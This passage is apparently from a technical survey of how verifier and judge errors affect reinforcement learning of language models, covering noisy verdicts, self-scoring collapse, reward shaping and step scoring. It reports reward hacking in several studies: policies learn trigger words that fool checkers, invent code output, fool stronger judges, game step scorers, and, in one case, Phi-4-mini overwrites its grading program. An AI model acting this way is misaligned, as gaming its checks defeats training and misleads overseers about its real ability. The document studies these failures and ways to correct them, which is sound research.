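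*SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, found much the same: its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was worth only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated more strongly between judges from the same model family (0.53) than between judges from different families (0.34), so adding another family helps more than adding another prompt. In this study, however, the panel did beat each of its members.

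Shared errors also make reward hacking harder to detect. If the three panel members in the Scale AI experiments were as closely correlated as Kohli's judges, they would be worth about 1.7 independent votes. Exploiting an error they shared with the training judge would look like real progress. Gupta and Joshi report such a case, in which a policy trained against judges that reason before answering learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge used to evaluate it. Its win rate on a creative-writing test was 89.6%.

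### Stronger writers and weaker verdicts

A judge also becomes less reliable when the model it grades is more capable. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, used 15 models to solve problems and to check one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. When Qwen2.5-72B checked maths solutions, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of the wrong ones by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Every model had produced at least one wrong solution to each problem in this comparison, so the gap doesn't merely reflect the stronger model failing on harder problems.

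The reason seems to be that weaker and stronger models make different kinds of mistakes. Weaker models often contradict themselves or make obvious errors. A stronger model may miss one case early on and then reason consistently from there, so its solution is coherent but its answer is wrong.

The effect on training data could be large. Suppose half of all attempts are correct and the judge accepts every correct one. If it also rejects 68% of the wrong ones, about 76% of the accepted attempts are correct. If it rejects only 17% of the wrong ones, that share falls to 55%, slightly above the 50% that would result from accepting everything.

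Gupta and Joshi found that more capable judges were clearly better on problems of medium difficulty, but that the improvement soon levelled off on hard ones. The judges often solved the problem themselves and compared their result with the one they were grading. On hard problems, their own solutions were often wrong, so they rejected correct work. They rejected 49.0% of correct solutions in the hardest quarter of the problems, compared with 0.6% in the easiest quarter.

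Zhou and colleagues compared different models rather than following one policy through training, so the fall from 68% to 17% can't be used to predict what happens in a single run. Under Scale AI's strong judge, for instance, the share of wrong credits didn't rise as the policy improved. The comparison is more relevant to a lab that keeps the same judge for several generations of models. A reference answer should also make the judge's task easier, because the judge no longer has to solve the problem.

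### Rewards from the policy's own answers

Some methods use no outside judge or answer key. With majority voting, the model being trained attempts a problem many times, and its most common answer serves as the key. *TTRL* (2025) introduced a version called test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the test questions without using their answers.

Suppose eight attempts at the primes problem give 78 three times, 77 twice, and 75, 80 and 58 once each. The vote makes 78 the answer key, although the correct answer is 77. GRPO then gives each attempt that answered 78 an advantage of +1.29, and each correct attempt −0.77. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the vote also discards how close the result was, so a narrow win produces the same key as a unanimous one.

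Even so, Gupta and Joshi report that the method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024. At the start of training, only 37% of the keys chosen by vote were correct, but 92% of the individual rewards were. This is possible because wrong answers tend to differ from one another, so when the key is wrong, most of the other wrong answers don't match it and still correctly get zero. But the remaining reward errors matter more than their small share suggests, because they include the attempts that match a wrong key, which training makes more likely. The size of the gain is also uncertain because AIME 2024 questions may have been in the model's pretraining data.

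Self-certainty is another such reward, and it doesn't require a final answer. It measures how far the policy's probabilities are from being equal at each token, then averages the result over the response. With a vocabulary of four tokens, the score is 0 if each has a probability of 0.25, 0.43 if one has 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, and 2.08 if one has 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. (The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from equal probabilities, in natural logarithms.) The score doesn't depend on which token is right, so a confident mistake scores as high as an equally confident correct answer.

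### Why self-scoring collapses

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) compares rewards based on agreement among a model's answers and rewards based on the model's confidence, and finds that all of them strengthen the answers the model already prefers. If 40% of attempts give the right answer and 30% give one particular wrong answer, training on the vote makes the right answer more common. If the shares are reversed, each update makes the wrong answer more common, so it wins the next vote more easily.

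Gupta and Joshi found that every self-scoring reward they tested first improved the model and later made it worse. When training used a full-sized set of problems, even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 updates. In one run with majority voting, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 updates, while the rewards kept rising. The timing of the collapse depended more on the model's initial abilities than on the details of the method. Training on small sets of problems avoided the collapse, which may help explain why early experiments on individual tests looked promising.

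An average score can hide the problems a model stops solving during training. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the correct answer to a problem can lose its majority among the policy's attempts and then disappear from them. Gupta and Joshi report that, across three models, the policy lost the correct answer to 21.6% of problems this way and newly solved only 0.7%. The average success rate still held steady or rose because the policy became more consistent on problems it could already solve.

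### Using the probability of a known answer

A third type of reward comes from the policy's own probabilities but still uses a reference answer. The policy writes out its reasoning, and the reward is the probability it then assigns to the reference answer. If that probability is 0.6, an exact-match checker would accept 60% of the answers sampled at that point, so the two rewards are equal on average when only one answer is correct. Using the probability avoids having to sample an answer and decide whether it matches the reference.

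A reward based on the probability of the whole reference answer shrinks as the answer gets longer, because the probabilities of its tokens are multiplied together. Five tokens at 0.8 each give only 0.33. RLPR instead uses the average probability per token, which here stays at 0.8. Gupta and Joshi report that on general questions, RLPR's reward ranked a correct response above a wrong one about 90% of the time, compared with 61% for a rule-based checker and 69% for a model-based one. But a correct answer in different words may still earn too little, because the reward depends on the exact wording of the reference.

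Unlike majority voting and self-certainty, this reward favours reasoning that leads to a reference answer from outside the model. The method replaces the checker, but someone still has to supply that answer.

### A few checks from outside

Self-scoring can work much better with a small amount of outside checking. Gupta and Joshi describe a method that tries to prove the most common answer in Lean before using it as the answer key. Averaged over nine tests, the method came within 0.2 points of training with the true answers for one model and matched it for two others. It checks only the most common answer to decide the rewards for a whole group of attempts, so it needs far fewer checks than a method that examines each attempt.

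In another experiment, using correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose those problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Labels are probably most useful where the policy's answers agree but are wrong, since voting alone would reinforce the error.

Even an unreliable check can help if it influences the result without deciding it alone. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses software tools to check the policy's answers, then holds a vote in which answers that pass count for more. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 25% to 39% of the answers that passed were correct, but the weighted vote still beat ordinary majority voting in all 15 combinations of models and tests. Discarding every answer that failed the check made results worse.

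Methods that stabilise self-scoring without adding outside information delay the collapse but can't correct a wrong answer that the policy gives consistently. He et al. see more promise in tasks where checking a solution is easier than finding one. In their early experiments, a model trained by verifying its own solutions to such tasks kept improving without collapsing.

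## What wrong verdicts do to training

Rule-based answer checkers reject around a tenth of correct maths answers, and weak test suites and judge models accept a lot of incorrect work. Training on these wrong verdicts sometimes does almost no harm and sometimes ruins the policy. Whether the errors depend on something the policy can learn to write matters more than the error rate.

### The signal that survives random errors

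Take a verifier whose errors depend only on whether a response is correct. It accepts each wrong response with probability FP (its false-positive rate) and rejects each correct one with probability FN (its false-negative rate), whatever else the response contains. Let *c* be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The expected verdict is then

FP × (1 − *c*) + (1 − FN) × *c* = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × *c* = FP + J × *c*

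J is the Youden index, which is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for a useless one. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves this equation and uses it to build a method for correcting training.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward. If a share *a* of the attempts is correct, the expected mean is FP + J × *a*, and the subtraction leaves

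J × (*c* − *a*)

Subtracting the mean reward from an attempt's expected reward leaves *J*(*c* − *a*), which is *J* times the signal a perfect verifier would give. The false-positive rate cancels out because it adds the same amount to every attempt's expected reward and to the mean.

A checker with 5% false positives and 10% false negatives has a J of 0.85. It accepts a correct attempt with probability 0.90 and a wrong one with probability 0.05. In a group of eight attempts with two correct, the expected mean reward is 0.2625, so on average a correct attempt scores 0.6375 above the mean and a wrong one 0.2125 below it. Without errors the distances would be 0.75 and 0.25, so the errors multiply both by 0.85, the value of J. Some updates will still push the weights the wrong way, but the errors average out over many groups.

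GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change too. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, after this division, the advantage of a correct attempt exceeds that of a wrong one by J/σ on average, where σ is the standard deviation of the verdicts. In the example, the errors reduce this gap from 2.31 to 1.93. The table applies the formula to two verifiers that both have a J of 0.85.

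| Pass rate | Gap with no errors | Gap with 15% false positives | Gap with 15% false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7.1 | 2.3 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 98% | 7.1 | 6.6 | 2.3 |

False positives weaken the training signal most on problems the policy rarely solves. At a 2% pass rate, a verifier that accepts 15% of wrong attempts will accept about seven wrong attempts for every correct one. False negatives do the most harm on problems the policy nearly always solves.

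### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues turn this gap into an equation for the course of training. If *w* is the probability that an attempt at a problem is wrong, and η is the learning rate, then in their simplest model

d*w*/d*t* = −η × (J/σ) × *w*²(1 − *w*)²

If J is positive, wrong attempts die out during training. If it is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if it is negative, wrong attempts take over. As long as J is positive, its size affects only how fast the policy improves. Rad and colleagues estimate that with a J of 0.5, the policy needs about twice as many steps to reach the same point as it would with perfect verdicts, so more computing power can make up for the errors.

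Gupta and Joshi tested this by training Qwen-2.5-3B on Python exercises while reversing verdicts at chosen rates. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative. But in runs of limited length, errors lowered the score even when J was positive. They report a score of 20.8 with clean verdicts. With a J of 0.3, the score was 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives. The gap between 16.0 and 14.6 fits the table above if the policy rarely solved most of these exercises.

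Longer training doesn't always close such a gap, even in theory. Gupta and Joshi point out that when a GRPO run includes the penalty for drifting from a reference copy, the equation's solution settles at a point that depends on J. A less accurate verifier therefore produces a worse policy, however long the run lasts.

### Experiments with reversed verdicts

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 maths problems and reversed every verdict on a random share of them. With 40% reversed, which gives a J of only 0.2, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all the verdicts were right. At 50%, where J is zero, the model failed to learn. The runs used PPO, so the result isn't specific to GRPO.

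Other models fail with fewer wrong verdicts. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of questions had reversed verdicts, even though the theory predicts only slower learning at that level of error (J = 0.4).

Lv and colleagues also trained on open-ended questions with reward models of different accuracy. In head-to-head comparisons, the policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net lead of only 4% over one trained with a 75%-accurate model, but about 25% over one trained with a 65%-accurate model. The least accurate reward model also gave scores that varied less between responses, so accuracy may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

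In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) asked whether it matters which verdicts are wrong together. They trained two models on MBPP's Python exercises and reversed 10% of the test results in four patterns. The table shows the best reward (roughly the share of tests passed) on 90 held-back exercises.

| Reversed together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing reversed | 0.900 | 0.905 |
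| All results for a whole group of attempts | 0.891 | 0.900 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.893 | 0.891 |
| All results for one attempt | 0.864 | 0.866 |
| Single results | 0.854 | 0.875 |

Reversing all the verdicts in a group did little harm. It flips the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a 10% rate the average signal keeps 80% of its strength. Errors in single attempts can also create a signal where there should be none. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, reversing every verdict leaves the rewards equal, so the weights don't change. Reversing just one verdict gives that wrong attempt an advantage of +2.65. At a 10% error rate per attempt, 57% of such groups have at least one reversed verdict. The resulting weight updates cancel out on average, but they make training less steady.

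The MBPP scores suggest that reversing verdicts on single outputs does affect the final result, contrary to Lv and colleagues' claim that it barely does. However, most of these comparisons are based on one or two runs.

With whole-group reversals, Qwen3 8B's scores late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean runs at error rates up to 20% and within about 2 points at 30%, then dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is larger than the measured losses. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

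Gupta and Joshi cite this study to support putting a verifier's precision ahead of its recall. The current version doesn't support that advice, because Plesner and colleagues state that their design can't separate the effects of precision from those of recall. They also replaced the tests with judge models, and the best reward was much higher with a judge of 30 billion weights (0.871) than with one of 4 billion (0.704). But they ran each judge only once, and the judges differed in more than one kind of error.

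El Mansouri and colleagues found the largest losses from random errors. Randomly reversing verdicts lowered their models' scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points, according to Gupta and Joshi. Their runs had a fixed length, a penalty for drift and no limit on how far one update could change a token's probability. Restoring that limit in a short test recovered about 6 points, so part of the loss came from the training recipe.

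### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Real verifiers seldom err at random. A string comparison that rejects a correct answer because of its format will reject that format every time, and a judge that wrongly accepts a stock phrase will accept it again. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. Once we know whether a response is correct, the chance of a random error doesn't depend on the response's content, whereas a systematic error does depend on it, for example on a format or a keyword. A systematic false positive is exploitable if the policy can produce the content that triggers it often enough for training to reinforce that content.

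To compare these errors, the team trained two models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program generated the sums, so the team always knew the correct answer and could add any error to a perfect verifier. The table shows the share of correct answers after 500 updates.

| Error added to the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
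| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

J measured at the start of training did not predict these results. A verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers at random has a J of 0.5, yet OLMo still reached 87.4% when trained with it. The "python" verifier made very few errors at first, so its J was close to 1, but OLMo trained with it ended at 2.0%. The pattern was the same in three repeated runs and in a model with 32 billion weights.

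Systematic false negatives did much less damage because the policy could learn to avoid them. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer written in English. Qwen switched to Chinese and then improved at the sums. OLMo kept using English but added repetitive words that made the language detector misidentify the language. A policy can adapt like this only if the verifier accepts some correct responses, so it learns nothing in a subject where the verifier rejects everything.

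An exploitable false positive does damage because training compares attempts within a group. An attempt to work out the sum is rewarded only when it is right, perhaps 60% of the time, but an attempt with the trigger is rewarded every time, so training favours the trigger. Once every attempt contains it, every reward equals the group mean and learning stops. The false-positive rate is then close to 1, and J has fallen from a high value to close to 0.

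The policy's accuracy at that point depends on what else it learned with the trigger. When the trigger was "Certainly", the policy put the word before ordinary working, which was mostly correct. When the trigger was "python", it wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that a perfect verifier would give to the attempts containing the trigger. In a group with two correct attempts out of eight, each correct attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. A trigger found in one correct attempt and one wrong attempt therefore has a conditional advantage of about +0.58, while a trigger found only in wrong attempts has −0.58.

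The team then ran dozens of further experiments, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of them show the range of outcomes:

| Trigger | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final share correct | Learned behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 | Uses the phrase in correct working |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 | Repeats the prompt and gives no answer |
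| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 | Uses the phrase in correct working |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 | Solves the sums without the phrase |

Among triggers with a negative conditional advantage, common ones led to collapse, while rare ones tended to disappear before the policy could exploit them. Triggers with a positive conditional advantage tended to spread even if they were rare, and performance stalled.

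Training with a verifier that makes fewer errors can produce a worse model. When the verifier accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer, it made fewer errors than when it accepted them on both sides. But training then pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate, and OLMo in particular did worse.

An unreliable trigger is harder to exploit. When "python" got an answer accepted only half the time, both models learned almost as well as with a perfect verifier. Relying on the word gave an average reward of 0.5, so a policy that could solve more than half its sums got more reward by solving them. When the word worked 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about 100 updates.

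The same error can also be harmless for one policy and disastrous for another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during its run, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect. A developer who tests a verifier with one policy therefore can't assume it is safe for the next.

### Shortcuts and wrong answer keys

The keywords in these experiments are artificial, but training against judge models has collapsed in much the same way. Models can also exploit gaps in a checker with fixed rules. Gupta and Joshi describe logic puzzles by Helff and colleagues in which a model sees labelled examples and has to find the rule behind the labels. The checker tests only whether the proposed rule reproduces those labels. One model trained with RLVR learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and did so on up to 74% of the hard puzzles.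 From about update 250, its rewards kept rising while its true performance stalled. With a redesigned checker, rewards and true performance stayed close together.

Some systematic errors, such as the varied bugs that MBPP's tests miss, offer no general trick to learn and do little harm. Wrong answer keys do more harm when they match mistakes the policy already tends to make. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, replaced correct keys with a model's own wrong answers. According to Gupta and Joshi, this lowered the average score over five maths tests by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. With more than one attempt per problem, the trained model solved fewer problems than the base model.

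These errors don't average out the way random ones do. If the key to the primes problem is 78, the checker rewards counting 1 as a prime every time the problem comes up, and other wrong keys may reward the same misconception. Training with more computing power then reinforces it. Zhu and Kang used wrong keys that matched the model's mistakes, while Lv and colleagues reversed verdicts at random, so their findings don't contradict each other.

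### Gains from random rewards

If a verifier accepts and rejects answers at random, J is zero and the policy shouldn't improve. But when Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, its MATH-500 score rose by 21.4 points, according to Gupta and Joshi, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025. Researchers have proposed three explanations.

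Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how far an update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20% in either direction, a token with probability 0.9 can't rise far enough to reach it, since that would take the probability to 1.08, so the limit restricts only its decreases. Random rewards push each token up and down equally often, but clipping leaves likely tokens with a small net push upwards. The policy therefore does more of what it already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that meant reasoning in code, which helped on MATH-500. The same habit ruined the policies trained on sums, so this push isn't generally useful.

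Another team points to contamination, the presence of test problems in the pretraining data. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, while Llama-3.1-8B did so for 3.8%. On a new test that the model couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. A third group argues that the clipping effect is too small to explain the gains, which depend instead on how strong the model already is. It found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

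More than one of these explanations may be right. Contamination fits the weak results on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, but it doesn't obviously explain gains in other model families. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open.

Whatever the cause, the dispute weakens some of the evidence that models tolerate wrong verdicts. Lv and colleagues also tried a reward that ignored the answer and counted phrases such as "first, I need to". It gave 0.025 for each of 40 phrases and subtracted a penalty for repetition. Qwen-2.5-7B peaked at 70.21% on MATH-500, almost as high as with 40% of verdicts reversed. Its score later fell because it kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space for an answer. If rewarding phrases can produce most of the gain, a high score after training on bad verdicts doesn't show that the model could learn anything new from them.

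This problem affects much of the field. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical. The experiments on generated sums avoid contamination and include OLMo models, but they test only one simple skill.

### Correcting the update

A developer who knows a verifier's error rates can try to undo their effect. Cai and colleagues propose two ways of doing this. Their backward correction solves the equation for the expected verdict to recover correctness:

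corrected reward = (verdict − FP) / J

For the checker with 5% false positives and 10% false negatives, an accepted attempt gets a corrected reward of 1.118 and a rejected one gets −0.059. Correct attempts then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with an error-free checker. But the corrected rewards grow in size as J shrinks. With 40% errors of each type, they become 3 and −2, so every mistaken verdict moves the weights much further.

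The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, FN. It multiplies the update from each accepted attempt by FN and from each rejected attempt by FN − 1, which are +0.1 and −0.9 in the example. The coefficient then averages 0 for correct attempts and −0.85 for wrong ones, so the policy improves by moving away from wrong answers. Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of rejected answers to a small model such as TinyV.

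Neither correction works if GRPO then normalises the result, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives 1.118 and −0.059 the same advantages as 1 and 0. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly as coefficients.

Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 in one test where false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real verifiers, the gains over an ordinary rule-based reward were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated error rates from labelled examples and gained up to 6.7 points on maths with a similar correction. Egashira and colleagues doubt the mechanism and describe the correction by Cai's team as effectively a change in the learning rate.

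Both methods assume that every wrong response is equally likely to be accepted. That assumption fails when answer keys match the model's own mistakes, and in that case the forward correction didn't help even when Zhu and Kang supplied the true error rates. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against an exploitable false positive. There is little reason to expect either method to work against one, because the formulas assign a wrong response with the trigger the same corrected reward as any other accepted response.

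A more targeted correction lowers the advantage of attempts that look like cheating. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wu and colleagues in which Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that graded its code. The model overwrote it in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems. The researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that accompanied shortcuts, and reduced the advantage of attempts that showed it strongly. Cheating fell to 24.9% of attempts, and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%.

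Occasionally using a reliable verifier can also help. When Egashira and colleagues used the perfect verifier for one update in ten, policies that would have stalled at a low level mostly kept improving. They had to use it for every second update to prevent the "python" collapse. In most cases the policy still wrote the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working.

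## Designing the reward function

Training maximises a reward that often combines the verifier's verdict with partial credit for unfinished work, a bonus for the right format, or penalties for length and for drifting from the starting model. These added terms help the policy learn when verdicts are rare, but the policy can also earn reward from each of them without solving the task.

### Partial credit

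A reward function can give partial credit on coding tasks by rewarding the share of tests passed. Suppose a task asks for the sum of the primes below *n* and has ten tests. Nine use values of *n* up to 2, for which the answer is 0, and the tenth checks that *n* = 20 gives 77. A stub that always returns 0 passes nine tests and earns a reward of 0.9.

The table shows what GRPO does with a group of one correct program, four stubs and three serious attempts that crash because of a typing error.

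| Attempt | Tests passed | Advantage, all-or-nothing | Advantage, partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 10 | +2.65 | +0.95 |
| Each stub | 9 | −0.38 | +0.73 |
| Each crashing program | 0 | −0.38 | −1.29 |

With partial credit, training reinforces the stub almost as strongly as the correct program and makes the policy less likely to produce programs that were one character from working. If the group had no correct program, all-or-nothing rewards would leave the weights unchanged, while partial credit would train the policy to produce the stub.

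A developer can avoid this case by counting only the tests that a stub fails. It is harder to make sure that every rewarded step is real progress. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025) describes a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm turned the block upside down.

### Format, length and cut-off answers

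In GRPO, a bonus of 0.1 for putting the answer in the right tags can produce as large an advantage as a reward of 1 for a correct answer, because the method divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight attempts are wrong and only one uses the tags, that attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as if it were the only correct one. Gupta and Joshi describe a variant, Dr. GRPO, that leaves out the division, so the same attempt would get +0.09.

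Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's length adjustment, which averages each attempt's contribution over its tokens. Under that adjustment, each token in a 10,000-token wrong answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a 1,000-token one. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

An explicit length penalty favors shorter answers. But when every attempt at a hard problem fails, the shortest one gets the highest reward, so the policy learns to stop early. Applying the penalty only to correct answers avoids this.

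Attempts that reach the token limit are also hard to score, because the reasoning may be sound but there is no final answer to check. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising these attempts adds noise to the reward. Leaving them out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long, perhaps because an attempt that reaches a long limit has usually gone wrong.

### Drift penalties and competing goals

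The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model, averaged over responses the policy writes. Developers multiply the divergence by a weight β and subtract the result from the reward.

The penalty limits how far a reward can move the policy. If the rest of the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the best policy multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by exp(J/β), where J is the verifier's Youden index and β is the penalty's weight. If the starting policy is correct 2% of the time and β is 0.2, the best policy is correct about 75% of the time with a perfect verifier (J = 1), but only 20% of the time with a J of 0.5. This calculation leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A smaller β raises both figures but gives the policy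 more freedom to exploit the verifier's errors.

A reward function also needs weights when a task has several goals. The reward for Google's AlphaChip, which arranges the parts of a computer chip, combines wire length, congestion and density. Patel and AJ report that engineers set the weights through extensive experiments and decided that wire length mattered most. The weights determine how much extra congestion a given reduction in wire length can offset, so they are a design decision that no verifier can check.

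### Bonuses that keep the best policy the same

Reward shaping means adding rewards to guide a policy. Some of these rewards can guide it without changing which policy is best. Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) recounts a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving towards its goal but no penalty for moving away, so it rode in circles around its starting point.

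In Klassen's simplified version, an agent loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and earns a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward therefore earns 2 points overall, and a move back loses 1. Each trip back and forth earns 1 point, and the agent can repeat it without limit, so it can eventually earn more this way than by reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to prevent this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and adds this bonus to each move from *s* to the next state *s*′:

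F = γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1. Values below 1 make later rewards count for less. If γ is 1 and the potential rises by 3 with each move towards the goal, a move forward earns a bonus of 3 and a move back loses it. Going back and forth then gives a total reward of −2, the same as without any bonus.

The best policy stays the same because the bonuses cancel along any route. With γ = 1, they add up to

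(Φ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)) + (Φ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)) + … = Φ(end) − Φ(start)

If every route ends at the same potential, the total shaping bonus depends only on the starting state, which the policy doesn't choose. Every policy's expected reward therefore shifts by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. Ng and colleagues proved that any other kind of bonus can change the best policy in some environments. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as better initial estimates of how good each action is.

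For a language model, the state is the text so far, and a natural potential is the chance that the attempt will succeed. The theorem doesn't cover the partial credit in the coding example, because the stub and the crashing program end with different scores. To meet the theorem's conditions, the reward function would have to subtract that credit at the end, leaving only the verdict.

### When a proxy can be hacked

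The reward used in training is a proxy for the true reward, which is what the designer wants. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and hackable otherwise.

The share of tests passed is a hackable proxy for solving tasks. Suppose a stub passes 90% of the tests without solving the problem. A policy that always writes the stub has a proxy reward of 0.9, while one that writes a correct program half the time and a crashing one otherwise has an expected proxy reward of only 0.5, even though it solves half its tasks. Always writing the correct program maximizes both the proxy and the number of tasks solved, but a policy in training may learn to write the stub first.

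Very few proxies are unhackable. A policy can mix good and bad outputs in any proportion, so if the proxy's scores are wrong about how much better one output is than another, the proxy will usually rank some pair of mixtures wrongly. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) summarises Skalse and colleagues' result that a useful unhackable reward has to rank all policies in the same order as the true reward. Potential-based shaping meets this condition. The requirement is looser for a limited set of policies, and Skalse and colleagues show that useful unhackable proxies always exist in that case.

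*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition that is easier to apply to a training run. It starts with a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's outputs, and counts a result as reward hacking only if the optimised policy earns less true reward than the base policy. Suppose a base policy solves 30% of its tasks. If training on such a proxy lowers this to 20%, the result is reward hacking. If training raises it only to 35% when a better reward would have raised it to 60%, the result doesn't count as hacking, although the policy has missed most of the possible gain.

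### Scoring each step

A process reward model gives partial credit for reasoning by scoring each step of a solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI had people label about 800,000 steps in maths solutions written by a model, and trained a second model to predict the labels. They tested it by having it choose the best of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition problems. Its choice was correct 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a model trained only on whether final answers were right and 69.6% for majority voting. This showed that step scores help to select among finished solutions, but the researchers didn't train a policy to maximise those scores.

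Labelling by hand is expensive, and Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the labels in this collection are wrong. A cheaper method is to sample several continuations from each step and count how many reach the known answer. If seven of eight do, the step gets a score of 0.875. This score measures the chance of reaching the right answer, not whether the reasoning is sound. If a solution to the primes problem lists 9 and leaves out 2 and 7, the numbers still add up to 77, so the faulty list gets a high score.

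DeepSeek tried step scoring for R1 and abandoned it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons:

- General reasoning has no clear division into steps.
- It is hard to tell whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing power and complicates the process.

The report still found step scores useful for ranking finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested.

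### Training against step scores

Later experiments support DeepSeek's third reason. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a 1.5-billion-weight policy on AIME problems using only step scores as the reward. With Skywork's scorer, which estimates the chance of success, the reward was the last step's score. With Qwen's, which looks for the first error, it was the lowest score for any step.

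With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. The scorer did not penalise this sentence because it contains no error.

To see what the Skywork scorer had been rewarding, the team rephrased the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. So style accounted for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. The other 57% remained after rephrasing, but it is unlikely to reflect much better mathematics because training included so few correct answers.

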